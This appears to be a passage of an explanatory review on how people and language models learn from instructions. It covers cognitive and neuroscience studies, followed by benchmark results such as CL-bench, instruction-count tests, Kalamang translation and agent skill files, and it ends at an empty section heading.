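Finding the right person to ask takes some competence too. Kruger and Dunning had the lowest and highest scorers from the grammar test mark five other students' tests. The highest scorers' marks had an average correlation of 0.66 with the true scores, compared with 0.37 for the lowest scorers. The lowest scorers could therefore tell good work from bad to some extent, but would have been less reliable at picking the classmate best able to help them. Seeing better answers also didn't lead them to lower their opinion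 of their own work. A novice who must decide when and whom to ask may therefore get less help than they need, even when plenty is available.

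## Do general reasoning and world knowledge explain how people learn from instructions?

General reasoning and world knowledge both help people learn from instructions, but they don't fully explain the ability. The best-supported explanation is that people quickly combine things they can already do. They must also keep applying the new combination while they act, and some patients with brain damage can't do this even though they understand the instructions.

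### Four explanations and what they predict

Cole and colleagues argue that people follow a new instruction by recombining component rules they have already mastered. A small stock of parts allows a very large number of combinations. The number of ways to choose *k* items from *n* is:

*n*! / (*k*! × (*n* − *k*)!)

For 100 concepts, the formula gives 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triplets, and healthy adults know tens of thousands of concepts. This is only a rough guide to the number of possible tasks, because many combinations make no sense. That is why the 12 rules in Cole's experiment made 64 tasks rather than the 220 triplets the formula allows. The formula also ignores order, which sometimes matters. Starting with 6, dividing by 2, multiplying by 3 and adding 1 gives 10, but adding the 1 first gives 10.5. The recombination theory predicts that people will do well on new combinations of practised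 rules and much worse when the rules themselves are new.

Another explanation is that people use general reasoning to work out what an instruction requires and hold the result in working memory. If so, people who score well on tests of reasoning and memory should follow instructions more accurately.

World knowledge could matter because instructions leave out a lot. Someone who hears "get the key and open the door" already knows that the key comes first and that the door is the way through. If people rely on this knowledge, they should struggle when objects have no familiar meaning and make mistakes when the familiar meaning is misleading.

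Finally, Kumar proposes that people evolved a disposition to interpret language as a guide to action. If so, this disposition should appear early in childhood and be weak or absent in most other animals.

These explanations are compatible, so a result that fits one of them isn't necessarily evidence against the others.

### Practised rules and new links

Practising the component rules in other combinations raised the first-attempt accuracy of people working under time pressure from 58% to 71%, which is the most direct evidence for recombination. Reasoning ability and world knowledge can hardly have changed during a practice session, so neither easily explains the improvement.

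Brain scans from the 64-task experiment also support the theory. Cole and other colleagues trained a computer program to distinguish four of the rules using activity in the lateral prefrontal cortex, on the outer side of the front of the brain, during practised tasks. When they tested it on scans of people doing new tasks, it distinguished five of the six pairs of rules better than chance, although only by a few percentage points. The brain therefore seems to reuse some activity from practised tasks when a familiar rule appears in a new one.

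Recombination also helps people who learn from examples. In *Curriculum learning for human compositional generalization*, participants learned which coloured shapes went with which locations, then had to place shapes they had not practised. The results suggest that they broke the problem into separate factors and recombined them. This skill is therefore probably not specific to verbal instructions.

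But an instruction can also link two things that have no prior connection. People know the word "butter" and can move their middle finger, but nothing they have practised connects the two. Ruge and colleagues found activity in the prefrontal cortex that was specific to individual pairings like this one, starting from the first time people used them. The activity was no weaker in the harder blocks, where people made more mistakes. So the extra mistakes may have come less from a weak memory of the rule than from a failure to act on it, as in goal neglect.

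### Reasoning ability and memory

In the same experiment, accuracy correlated with scores on a test of reasoning about visual patterns, at 0.35 in the harder blocks and 0.32 in the easier ones. Reasoning scores therefore account statistically for only about 10–12% of the differences in accuracy between people. Accuracy did not correlate reliably with how many digits people could repeat, so simple short-term memory doesn't explain those differences either.

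Duncan and colleagues found a stronger correlation, 0.57, but they deliberately recruited people with a wide range of IQs and gave them more complicated rules, both of which could raise a correlation.

These results support a role for reasoning, but they don't show whether reasoning helps people follow instructions or whether the same underlying skill explains both. A reasoning test is itself an unfamiliar task that starts with instructions, so people may score well on it because they are good at putting a new task together.

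### What brain damage shows

In the 1960s, Brenda Milner and Alexander Luria studied patients with damage to the lateral prefrontal cortex. According to Cole and colleagues, these patients had normal language and seemed to understand and remember instructions, but were profoundly unable to carry them out. Luria thought that a patient's plan of action, if there was one, lost its influence on behaviour, as *Disorganized behavior on Link's cube test is sensitive to right hemispheric frontal lobe damage in stroke patients* explains.

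*Brenda Milner*, a review of her research, describes a test with a similar result. Patients had five minutes to doodle as many designs as they could, without drawing anything recognisable. Those with damage to the right frontal lobe drew few designs and often broke the rule, for example by drawing stick people.

So understanding the words is not enough, and world knowledge probably isn't either, since patients who can explain what they should do presumably still know what the objects are. Their failures don't show whether the problem is in reasoning or in a specialised ability to follow instructions, because damage to the same network of frontal and parietal regions also lowers scores on reasoning tests.

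Not all frontal damage has this effect. *The Paradox of the Frontal Lobe Paradox. A Scoping Review* describes EVR, an accountant who had the lower and inner parts of his frontal lobes surgically removed. He still had an IQ above 130 and did well on tests, but he couldn't do his job properly, and simple everyday tasks took him hours. The review suggests that such patients may cope with tests because the rules are clear. EVR's difficulty was almost the opposite of what Milner and Luria saw, and his damage was in a different part of the frontal lobes. His case suggests that someone can reason well and follow explicit rules but still be unable to organise a task that nobody has spelled out.

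Damage to the hippocampus, which is essential for forming lasting memories of events, has a different effect. A patient known as H.M. became amnesic in 1953 after surgeons removed this region on both sides of his brain. He could still follow the rules for tracing a shape he could see only in a mirror, although he couldn't store those rules in long-term memory. *Further Analysis of the Hippocampal Amnesic Syndrome* (Milner, Corkin and Teuber, 1968) reports that he also acquired new motor skills.

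Other patients showed the same pattern as H.M. In 1965 Milner tested a large group of patients on a visual maze with a complex set of rules. Patients with hippocampal damage could follow the rules, as could those with damage in various other places, and only those with lateral prefrontal damage could not. People can therefore carry out a new instruction without forming a lasting memory of it, as long as they can keep it in mind while they work.

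### Removing familiar meanings from a video game

*Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) measured how much world knowledge helps by redrawing a simple game. In the original, players climb ladders, avoid spikes and an angry pink creature, collect a key and take it to a door. Most of the new versions changed only how the game looked. The researchers recruited a different 120 people for each version and told them to finish as quickly as possible using the arrow keys, without telling them the goal.

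| Version of the game | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Normal-looking ladders that needed an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects and ladders drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space drawn to look like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Misleading objects, such as ice cream in place of spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Disguised empty space, with no two platforms or ladders alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
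| Plain blocks hidden among decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All of these visual clues removed | about 20 | about 40 |

Recognizing familiar objects helped players work out the goal. Nearly everyone who could see the key and the door went to the key first, compared with 42 of the 120 who saw only blocks. But very general assumptions seem to have mattered more than knowing what a key is for. Players lost the most time when they could no longer assume that anything that stands out is worth exploring, or that similar-looking things behave similarly.

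The 20-minute average probably understates how hard the last version was, because many people gave up, and they would probably have taken longer than those who finished. The researchers had to raise the payment from $1 to $2.25 to keep others playing.

Redrawing a game can also make it harder to see, which would slow people down regardless of what they knew about keys and ladders. Dubey and colleagues checked this with a learning algorithm that started with no knowledge of the world and learned by trial and error. Its performance barely changed when they hid the meanings of objects, disguised the objects or disguised the empty space. It needed nearly twice as many actions when similar things no longer looked alike, probably because its neural network had a built-in tendency to treat similar patches of the screen the same way. These results are good evidence that the human players slowed down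 because they couldn't use what they knew. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the algorithm played a smaller game, and a screen that looks cluttered to a person may be no harder for a program.

World knowledge can also mislead people. In another game, 30 people saw a robot and a princess, assumed the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. They missed rewards hidden in the empty space, and a program that moved at random collected almost four times as much as they did.

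Nobody in these experiments received an explanation of the game, so the results show how much people rely on world knowledge when they have no instructions. A sentence such as "take the green block to the orange one" might restore much of what the redrawing removed. The experiment by Colas and colleagues suggests that it would, because written advice helped people play games in which every object was a coloured square and nothing looked familiar.

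### Reading the manual for an Atari game

*Human Learning in Atari* (Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues, 2017) compared world knowledge with instructions more directly, using Frostbite, an old game in which the player jumps between ice floes and builds an igloo. The table shows how people scored in their first game.

| What the players had | People | Average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
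| Only the names of the control keys | 71 | 356 | 167–545 |
| The same, with the animals blurred | 63 | 417 | 216–618 |
| A video of a fairly good player | 72 | 1,144 | 683–1,605 |
| The original instruction manual | 72 | 1,848 | 1,144–2,552 |

People who read the manual scored about five times as much as those who had only the controls. Both groups presumably had much the same reasoning ability and world knowledge, so the difference must come from what the manual explained, mainly the goal and what each object does. Reading the manual or watching the video helped about as much as five minutes of normal play. The intervals for the manual and the video overlap a good deal, so they don't show that reading works better than watching.

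Blurring the animals in Frostbite did not significantly change the scores. Tsividis and colleagues conclude that knowledge of particular objects does little to explain how quickly people learn such games, and argue that general assumptions about how objects behave matter more. They point out that a bird could be food or a threat, and that the birds in Frostbite push the player around, which real birds rarely do.

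This conclusion is stronger than the blurring experiment justifies. Players could still easily recognise the water, the ice floes and the igloo, so they could use much of what they already knew. Scores also varied widely. Based on the published intervals, the effect of blurring could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of about 215 points, more than half the normal score, to a gain of about 340.

The results fit those of Dubey and colleagues better than they first appear to. Recognising objects helps when a game follows the ordinary rules of the world, such as when a key opens a door. It helps much less when the game departs from those rules, as when birds shove people off the ice, and a manual is most useful in these cases. A stronger test would give the manual to some of the people playing with blurred objects. If it helped them as much as it helped people who saw the objects normally, recognising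 the objects would not be essential for using an explanation.

### A network that recalls a list of rules

Another way to test an explanation is to build a simple network that works as the explanation describes and see whether it can follow instructions. Huang, Hazy and colleagues (2013) tested recombination this way in *Assembling Old Tricks for New Tasks*. Their network has a slow pathway for habits and a fast pathway, modelled on the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex, for new instructions.

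The network first learned a vocabulary of ten commands, each linked to a movement. It then memorised ten new rules of the form "if you see this, do that". In the final test, it was given each stimulus without the command and had to recall the command and make the movement. It made no mistakes in 20 runs, each with different rules. It also made none when the researchers had first trained it in habits that conflicted with the new rules.

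The network had more preparation than a single reading of the rules before it achieved this perfect score. While it memorised the rules, the researchers corrected its errors until it had recalled every rule correctly for several rounds. It also didn't have to interpret sentences, because a single unit stood for each command. Huang and colleagues say that people can only be instructed in tasks whose basic elements they already know. They built this assumption into the network, so its success can't confirm it. Because the network never failed to act on a rule it had memorised, it doesn't explain goal neglect.

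The network's reliance on the hippocampus seems to conflict with the evidence from H.M. and Milner's other patients. Huang and colleagues cite studies in which patients with hippocampal damage were worse at learning and using new links between stimuli and responses. The most likely explanation is that the tasks differed. A person can hold a short set of rules in working memory, perhaps by silently repeating them, but ten arbitrary pairings are too many for most people. Huang and colleagues suggest that people may be able to follow simple rules this way without the hippocampus.

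### A network that follows sentences

Riveland and Pouget (2024), in *Natural language instructions induce compositional generalization in networks of neurons*, built a network that follows instructions written as whole sentences. It had to learn 50 simple laboratory tasks. In one, the correct response was in the direction of the stronger of two signals, and in another it was in the direction of the weaker one. A language model already trained on large amounts of text turned each instruction into a list of numbers, and a second network used the list to decide how to respond.

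Riveland and Pouget trained the network on 45 tasks and tested it on the other five, then repeated this with different tasks left out. The best version was right 83% of the time on its first attempt at an unseen task. A control network, which received an arbitrary label in place of each instruction, scored 39%. Some of that score came from learned behavior common to all the tasks, such as waiting for the signal to respond. A version that received a hand-coded description of each task's structure scored 88%, so the instructions conveyed most of what the network needed.

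In a further test, the researchers swapped the instructions for two unseen tasks. The best versions of the network lost the most accuracy, which indicates that they were using the meaning of the sentences. In another test, the researchers left several tasks from the same family out of training, and accuracy fell to 71–72%. The network did better when it had practised close relatives of the new task, as the recombination theory predicts.

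The network seems to succeed because it represents related tasks in a consistent way. Suppose that the signals can arrive through channel A or channel B, and that the network has practised three of the four possible tasks. Simple arithmetic on their lists of numbers then gives an approximate list for the fourth:

weaker on A ≈ weaker on B − stronger on B + stronger on A

The subtraction leaves the difference between "weaker" and "stronger", and the addition applies that difference to channel A. The best version scored 82% on an unseen task of this kind. A version built on a large form of GPT-2, an early language model, did not separate "weaker" from "stronger" properly and scored 6%.

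The networks did worse on instructions containing an "if". The version that received hand-coded descriptions lost less accuracy, so part of the difficulty came from the more complicated sentences. People in Duncan's experiments similarly neglected exceptions that applied only when a particular cue appeared, but the causes could be quite different.

The network shows that a system can perform many new tasks by combining practised skills, guided by language, without social motives or step-by-step reasoning about the instruction. People may not do it the same way, and they can presumably fall back on reasoning when an instruction doesn't resemble anything they have practised. The network also can't be used to test Kumar's proposal, because its training rewarded it only for doing what the instruction required, which gave it a disposition to follow instructions from the start.

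*Constructing neural network models from brain data reveals representational transformations linked to adaptive behavior* (Ito, Yang and colleagues, 2022) describes a model based more closely on the human brain. The researchers estimated the connections between brain regions from scans of people at rest, then fed the model the activity recorded while people saw the rules and stimuli of a version of the 64-task experiment. The model predicted the correct finger responses better than chance, although the researchers had never trained it on the tasks. Existing connections may therefore be enough for people to apply a new combination of rules, without slow rewiring. But above-chance performance is a much lower standard than the roughly 90% accuracy that people reach.

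### Did evolution prepare people to follow instructions?

Kumar bases the case for an evolved disposition partly on research into natural pedagogy. According to this theory, babies recognise from cues, such as the special tone adults use with infants, that someone is teaching them, and they give priority to what they learn this way. Kumar also cites over-imitation, in which children copy steps that serve no purpose. In a 2005 experiment by Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten, children copied an adult's irrelevant actions, while chimpanzees skipped them and went straight for the goal.

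Over-imitation suggests that children trust a teacher even when they can't see the point of an action. But the children were copying a demonstration, which doesn't require understanding a sentence or combining rules. Kumar also cites a computer tournament in which social learning benefited whole groups, but that tournament was mainly about copying too. These findings are much stronger evidence for a disposition to learn from others than for one specific to verbal instructions.

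Dogs reliably follow a human's pointing or gaze to the right object, while chimpanzees often do no better than chance without extensive training. Dog puppies also do better than wolf puppies of a similar age, which suggests that domestication strengthened the tendency. As Kumar acknowledges, dogs still can't recombine tasks through language as people do, so an animal can readily follow signals without the flexibility that makes human instruction powerful. Kanzi carried out new spoken requests, but only simple ones, which suggests that this flexibility is a matter of degree.

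Kumar compares the proposed disposition to the instruction tuning of language models. Early models such as GPT-3 had a great deal of knowledge and could pick up a task from a few examples, but they did not reliably follow instructions until developers trained them to. So machines, at least, can have knowledge without a disposition to follow instructions. But the same comparison weakens the case that the disposition evolved in people, because the models acquired it through training. Children might acquire it the same way, from years of praise, correction and schooling.

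Kumar's position paper lists predictions that researchers have yet to test. Some of them wouldn't distinguish an evolved disposition from recombination even if they were correct. For example, Kumar expects that briefly disrupting the lateral prefrontal cortex while someone reads an instruction would impair performance on new tasks more than on practised ones. Cole and colleagues would expect the same, since they think this region assembles new combinations of rules.

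Kumar's proposed studies of toddlers and other primates could be more informative if they separate willingness from understanding. A toddler may ignore an instruction because they don't know the words, or follow it because they have learned that obeying pleases adults. Researchers could give toddlers instructions they clearly understand but have no reason to follow, and compare children whose parents differ in how often they give instructions and reward obedience. If very young children followed such instructions equally often whatever their upbringing, the case for an evolved disposition would be much stronger.

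## How well do language models apply rules they have just read?

Instruction tuning and related training greatly improved how language models respond to requests. In 2022, OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-weight model trained to follow instructions over those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights.

Current models carry out most short requests without trouble, but they have much more difficulty reading a long document full of unfamiliar rules and then applying those rules to a problem. CL-bench, a test that researchers at Tencent and Fudan University published in February 2026, measures this kind of context learning.

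### A test made of unfamiliar rules

Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had experts write 500 contexts for CL-bench containing knowledge that is unlikely to be in a model's training data. Some of this knowledge is invented, such as the legal system of a fictional country or a programming language with its own syntax. Some alters real material, for example by changing a scientific definition, and some comes from obscure or very recent documents. The average input is about 10,000 tokens (words or parts of words), or very roughly 8,000 words of English.

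The contexts come with 1,899 tasks. In some, the model must apply specialist knowledge, for example by deciding a case under the fictional country's precedents. In others, it must use a formal system, such as the rules of a new game, or follow a procedure from a manual. In the last group, the model must instead work out a law from experimental data or reason inside a simulated world. About half of the tasks depend on earlier ones in the same conversation.

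Each CL-bench task has a list of yes-or-no requirements, 16.6 on average and 114 at most. A language model, GPT-5.1, checks the answer against the list. Scoring is all-or-nothing, so an answer that meets 16 of 17 requirements gets no credit.

When Dou and colleagues removed the contexts, the model they tested solved less than 1% of the tasks, which shows that models can't solve them from memory. It doesn't quite show that everything in the contexts was new to the models, because a model that had already learned the subject would still fail if the instructions for laying out the answer were only in the context.

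Using a model as the judge adds some uncertainty. People who reviewed its verdicts on 100 answers found them more than 90% accurate, but small errors matter with lists this long. If the judge wrongly rejected 2% of the requirements an answer had met, a perfect answer to an average-length task would pass only about 72% of the time. The judge can also be too generous. *ContextGuard* (2026), which tests a way for models to audit their own answers, judges each requirement separately three times, partly to reduce overestimation.

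### A drone delivery

In one of the published examples, the model is given the technical documentation for the software of SkyNet Logistics, a fictional drone delivery company. The documentation lists the commands for navigation, cargo and safety. The model has to turn an operator's requests into a sequence of these commands and explain its reasoning. It must refuse unsafe requests and offer a safe alternative that uses only documented commands.

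The operator asks for an urgent delivery of hazardous material to Sector 4 by drone D-998 in gusting wind. The operator also tells the model to skip the safety checks by using `force_launch_override()`, a command that does not exist.

To answer well, the model therefore has to reject the command because it is missing from the documentation, and then write a sequence that would work. That sequence must include the drone's number, the destination, and a command that requests airspace, as the law in this scenario requires.

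Google's Gemini 3 Pro refused the invented command but met only two of the four requirements in this simplified version of the task. Its alternative left out the request for airspace, although its explanation mentioned a related error code, and never filled in the drone (D-998) or the destination (Sector 4). The difficulty of the material is unlikely to explain these omissions, because the operator's request gave the drone and the destination, and the documentation's section on safety included the airspace command.

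### How the models scored

Dou and colleagues tested ten models, all set to reason at length before answering. GPT-5.1 solved the most tasks, 23.7%, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 with 21.1%. DeepSeek V3.2 came last with 13.2%, and the average was 17.2%. Extra reasoning helped GPT-5.1 only a little, since it still solved 21.2% at a low reasoning setting. Its successor, GPT-5.2, solved 18.1%.

The type of rule made a large difference. Every model solved more than 29% of the tasks about laws and regulations, and GPT-5.1 solved more than 40%, but most models solved less than 15% of the tasks about invented mathematics. Scores fell when a task called for legal advice rather than a ruling under explicit provisions, and Qwen 3 Max's fell by more than 25 percentage points. The models therefore did best when they could find the relevant clause and apply it as written. They did worst, averaging 11.8%,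 on tasks where nobody had stated the rule and they had to find a pattern in data or work within a simulation.

Scores also fell as inputs got longer. Claude Opus 4.5 scored more than 20 points lower on the longest inputs than on the shortest. Length may not be the only cause, because long documents could also come with harder tasks or more requirements.

Newer models have improved only slightly on these results. GPT-5.4 had the highest score, 27.9%, according to a May 2026 issue of The Aggregate Digest, a newsletter that tracks AI test scores, while Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 20.8%. Both models now have successors, so these figures probably understate what the best models can do.

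GPT-5.4 did worse on a companion test that uses everyday material. *CL-bench Life* (2026) contains 405 tasks based on material such as group chats, personal notes and exercise logs. In one, the model has to read a long chat about a book club dinner and work out the final date and place, who is coming, and whether the plan suits everyone. GPT-5.4 came first with 19.3%, and ten models averaged 13.8%. These tasks have fewer requirements (13.2 on average), so longer lists of requirements can't explain the lower score. Models often made errors such as confusing the people in a group chat, and task length had little to do with which tasks they solved.

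### Why a model can meet most requirements and solve few tasks

Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) examined GPT-5.1's failures on CL-bench in *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification*. With medium reasoning, the model solved 22.6% of the tasks but met 76.0% of the individual requirements.

All-or-nothing scoring makes some gap inevitable. If errors were independent, the *p*ⁿ formula for a procedure of *n* steps would apply to a list of requirements too. For a task of average length:

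0.76^16.6 ≈ 0.01

0.90^16.6 ≈ 0.17

A model that met each requirement 76% of the time would solve about 1% of the tasks, and one that met each requirement 90% of the time would solve only about 17%. A model would have to meet each requirement about 91% of the time to solve 22.6% of the tasks.

GPT-5.1 did about twenty times better than the formula predicts, so its errors must have clustered in some tasks, leaving others nearly free of mistakes. If it met 99% of the requirements on a quarter of the tasks and 68% on the rest, for example, the average would still be about 76%, but it would solve around 21% of the tasks, nearly all of them from the easier quarter.

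Errors could cluster like this because some documents are harder than others, or because a single misunderstanding can break many requirements at once. For example, a model that misreads how a game scores points may get every total wrong. Part of the gap also comes from differences in the number of requirements per task. At 76% per requirement, a model would solve a task with five requirements 25% of the time, and such short tasks raise the overall score well above what the average number of requirements suggests.

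A model can therefore get a low score even when it understood much of what it read. It might interpret a contract correctly but fail because it put the sections of its answer in the wrong order. A person reading the answer may not care about the order, but software that expects a fixed format could reject it.

Zhong and colleagues go further and describe most of the failures as near-misses. Their own figures don't fully support this. GPT-5.1 missed exactly one requirement in 281 tasks, which is only about a fifth of the tasks it failed. On the average task, it met 71.9% of the requirements. Since it met all of them on the tasks it solved, the average for the tasks it failed must be lower:

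(71.9 − 22.6) / (100 − 22.6) ≈ 0.64

On a typical failed task, the model missed more than a third of what the experts asked for. Some of these answers were nearly right, but many had serious faults.

Later models show the same gap between partial and complete success on other work. *FrontierChallenge* (2026) tests whether AI agents can complete scientific workflows. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 87.9 out of 100 but fully completed only 20.6% of the tasks. Grok 4.6 averaged 86.6 and fully completed the same share.

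### Rules that are in the text but not in the question

Zhong and colleagues wanted to know what kind of requirement GPT-5.1 was missing. In their example, a model reads a long document about a stream of numbered events and then receives a short request to log anything unusual. The document says that if a number is missing from the sequence, the log must contain the exact phrase "Sequence_Gap_Warning". If the model notices the missing number but describes it in its own words, the log is invalid.

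A local specification is a rule about the form of an answer, the procedure to follow, the checks to make or the action to take. The other requirements concern the facts and conclusions in the answer. Two automatic classifiers sorted all of the requirements. Both labeled 55.4% as local specifications and 22.6% as factual content, and they gave different labels to the remaining 22.0%.

Only 23.3% of the local rules could be inferred from the user's question, but 95.5% could be traced to the question or the context, usually because the document stated them outright. The experts who wrote the tests therefore seldom judged answers by hidden preferences. The model was given the rules but had to identify them as relevant.

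In the 281 tasks where GPT-5.1 missed exactly one requirement, that requirement was a local rule 75.3% of the time, well above the 55.4% expected if it missed every kind equally often. But across all tasks, GPT-5.1 did about as well on local rules as on other requirements. Averaged over the kinds of local rule that Zhong and colleagues list, it met about 77%, compared with 76% for requirements in general. Difficulty with local rules therefore doesn't explain why so many other answers contained several mistakes.

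The model followed some kinds of local rule more often than others. It followed about 80% of the rules that forbade something or required a check, but only 68% of those about order, 66% of those about completeness or exact wording, and 59% of those about role or tone.

### Listing the rules before answering

When Zhong and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 to list the local rules that applied to a task, its lists covered 94.4% of the rules in the experts' scoring lists, which it had not seen. Fewer than 0.5% contradicted them. The model could evidently find these rules when asked. Coverage can overstate this ability, though, because a long list can include the right rule among many that don't matter.

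They turned this into a four-step procedure. The model lists the rules, writes a draft based on them, checks the draft against each rule, and fixes any errors. The procedure helped all three models they tried.

| Model | Requirements met, ordinary request | Requirements met, with the procedure | Tasks solved, ordinary request | Tasks solved, with the procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 81.1% | 22.6% | 28.1% |
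| Gemini 3 Pro | 70.3% | 76.8% | 16.1% | 22.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 69.4% | 74.6% | 14.1% | 19.4% |

Further tests suggest that the rules themselves improved the model's performance, not just the extra computing. When Zhong and colleagues gave the model a list of rules from a different task, it did worse than with no list. General criticism of the draft, with the same amount of computing, did not help, and neither did writing the answer before the list. They also tried twelve existing methods that help a model find relevant passages, reorganise a document or correct itself, and none raised the score by more than a point. Searching for passages based on the question tends to miss rules that aren't mentioned in it.

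Even with the procedure, GPT-5.1 failed 72% of the tasks. Its score rose by 5.6 points, but it would have risen by about 11 if the model had corrected just the answers that broke a single local rule. Its lists covered 94% of the local rules, but its final answers met only about 82% of them. Some of the listed rules may have been too vague to be useful, but part of the difference looks like goal neglect in people. The resemblance is only in behaviour, because a model can reread its list at any time and doesn't have to hold it in memory as a person does.

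### Following many instructions at once

Tests that vary only the number of instructions make it less likely that the models scored low because they had to keep track of 17 requirements.

*Curse of Instructions*, a 2024 study now mainly of historical interest, gave models up to ten simple instructions that a program could check. GPT-4o followed all ten only 15% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 44%. Each extra instruction made the others slightly harder to follow. For any given number of instructions, the chance of following all of them closely matched the *p*ⁿ formula. Errors seem to have been nearly independent, unlike in CL-bench, probably because the instructions had little to do with each other. For example, a model that leaves out a required word can still write the right number of paragraphs.

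Models improved quickly at this kind of task. In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (2025), Jaroslawicz and colleagues asked 20 models to write a business report that included up to 500 specified words. The best reasoning models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, were nearly perfect up to about 150 words, after which their accuracy declined. Other models got steadily worse from the start, and the weakest dropped sharply and then levelled off at a low score. When given 500 words, the best model included 68%. Models were also more likely to include words near the beginning of the list.

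One of these models, o3, also took the CL-bench test and solved 17.8% of the tasks. It could follow 150 explicit instructions almost without error, so a list of 17 requirements can hardly have been too long for it. The kind of instruction matters more, because an instruction to include a specific word takes no interpretation, while a CL-bench requirement may depend on a calculation, a legal judgement, or a rule in the middle of a manual that the question doesn't mention.

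The number of steps also matters when they come one after another. *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (November 2026) tests models on long command-line tasks divided into segments that they must pass in order. On tasks with six segments, Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed each segment 88% of the time on average and passed all six in 47% of its attempts. GLM-5.3-Flash averaged 74% per segment and passed all six in 16% of its attempts. These figures fit the formula by definition, because each average is the sixth root of the overall pass rate, so they cannot show whether errors are independent. They do show that, even with models from late 2026, a modest difference in reliability on each segment becomes a nearly threefold difference over a whole task.

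### Learning a language from a grammar book

When a context contains both explanations and worked examples, you can't tell from a good score which of them the model used. The clearest illustration comes from Kalamang, a language that has fewer than 200 speakers in Indonesian New Guinea and barely appears on the internet.

In *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (2023), Tanzer and colleagues gave language models a linguist's grammar of Kalamang, a word list and a few hundred translated sentences, then asked them to translate new sentences. They scored each translation from 0 to 100 by how many short sequences of letters it shared with a correct one. The best models scored 44.7 when translating into English and 45.8 into Kalamang. A person who had studied the same materials scored 51.6 and 57.0. In 2024 Google reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could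 take in the whole book at once, translated from English into Kalamang about as well as that person.

The model may have learned from the book's explanations of how the language works, or from its many example sentences with translations. Aycock and colleagues tested these separately in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* (2024). They gave models only the examples or only the explanations, and compared the results with those from the whole book.

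Almost all of the benefit came from the examples, so in the terms used for people, the models had learned mainly from demonstration. Aycock and colleagues found no evidence that the models used the grammatical explanations effectively when translating, and they got similar results for Nepali and Guarani. When they fine-tuned a conventional translation program on the example sentences, it did about as well as a language model with the book.

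The explanations may have failed because examples suit translation so well. A translated sentence shows vocabulary, word order and endings in the form the model has to produce. An explanation of how Kalamang marks possession provides at most one of these, and the model has to combine it with many other explanations to write a single sentence. A summary of the language's grammatical features did help with judging whether a sentence is grammatical and with labelling the parts of words, two tasks that depend more directly on grammar.

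Aycock and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Flash and a small version of Llama 3.1, which are weak by the standards of 2026, so their finding may not hold for current models, even for Kalamang. The CL-bench results suggest that the finding doesn't hold for stated rules in general. Among the local rules that Zhong and colleagues traced, 71.6% came from explicit statements in the task or context and only 2.0% from examples. GPT-5.1 met about 77% of the local rules, which it could hardly have done if it had learned only from examples. The models also scored relatively well on laws and regulations, which suggests some ability to use a rule as written.

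To settle the question for translation, researchers could repeat the Kalamang experiment with a current model, again separating the explanations from the examples. They could also change a rule in the explanations, such as the order of subject and verb, and leave out every example that would reveal the original order. A model that followed the changed rule in new sentences would have to be using the explanation.

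## Do written procedures make AI systems better at unfamiliar work?

Written procedures usually make AI agents better at unfamiliar work, but how much they help depends on the task, the agent and who wrote the procedure. Researchers measure the benefit by running the same system on the same tasks with and without the procedure. CL-bench can't show how much a procedure helps, because its tasks are almost impossible without the accompanying document.

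Researchers had earlier built systems that people could teach through dialogue, including Instructo-Soar in 1993 and its successor Rosie. Lawley and MacLellan's *VAL* (2024) describes another, which prompted its teacher to explain any unfamiliar step. Most current evidence concerns skill files, which an agent can open while it works.

### How much do skill files add?

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with and without skill files written by people who knew the work. The files explain how to do a kind of work but don't contain the answer to the task. The latest version of the test has 87 tasks, such as estimating flood risk from river records or tracking a hedge fund's investments through its regulatory filings. All but six would take a specialist at least an hour.

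The researchers tested 18 configurations. Each was a model paired with a harness, the software that gives the model tools and runs it as an agent. Every configuration made three attempts at each task with the files and three without. A program checked the results, and an attempt passed only if it met every requirement.

The average pass rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%, a gain of 16.6 percentage points. All 18 configurations improved, but GLM 5.1 gained 25.7 points and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite only 4.1. A system that already passes many tasks has less room to improve, so Li, Liu and colleagues also calculate the share of failures that the files removed:

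share removed = (pass rate with files − pass rate without) / (100 − pass rate without)

GPT-5.5 had the highest score, rising from 51.5% to 67.3% with the files in a harness called OpenHands. The files removed about 33% of its failures, compared with an average of 25.5% across all configurations.

The ten tasks that improved most account for 46% of the total gain. They gained 67 points on average, while the other 77 averaged about ten. On the flood task, agents without a skill file improvised their own statistics and passed 1.9% of the time. With a skill file that named the US Geological Survey's standard method and the exact software functions to use, they passed 68.5% of the time. Natural science tasks gained 28.8 points on average. Software engineering tasks gained only 11.6, probably because models had already learned many of the relevant procedures in training.

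The 16.6-point gain is an optimistic estimate because it comes from using good procedures on tasks that need them. Contributors had to submit tasks that were much easier with a skill file, and reviewers rejected tasks where the files made no measurable difference. The files were also unusually good, averaging 10.1 out of 12 on the researchers' quality scale, compared with 6.2 for skill files published online.

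Other studies find smaller gains under less favourable conditions. In *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents*, Belikova, Parchiev and colleagues (2026) tested thirteen models on 382 workplace tasks with only 22 skill files, each covering a broad area such as spreadsheets or databases. The models answered in one go, without tools. The files raised the share of tasks fully solved by an average of 2.8 percentage points, and even this figure uses the better of two versions of the files for each model.

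*An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested skill files that developers had published online. On 23 of the SkillsBench tasks, GPT-5.5 passed 36% of its attempts without a file, 42% with the online file that looked most relevant, and 49% with the SkillsBench file. Qwen3.5-27B, a weaker model, passed 17%, 14% and 19% in the same three conditions. Someone who downloads a plausible skill file will therefore probably gain much less than 16.6 points.

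### What happens when models write their own?

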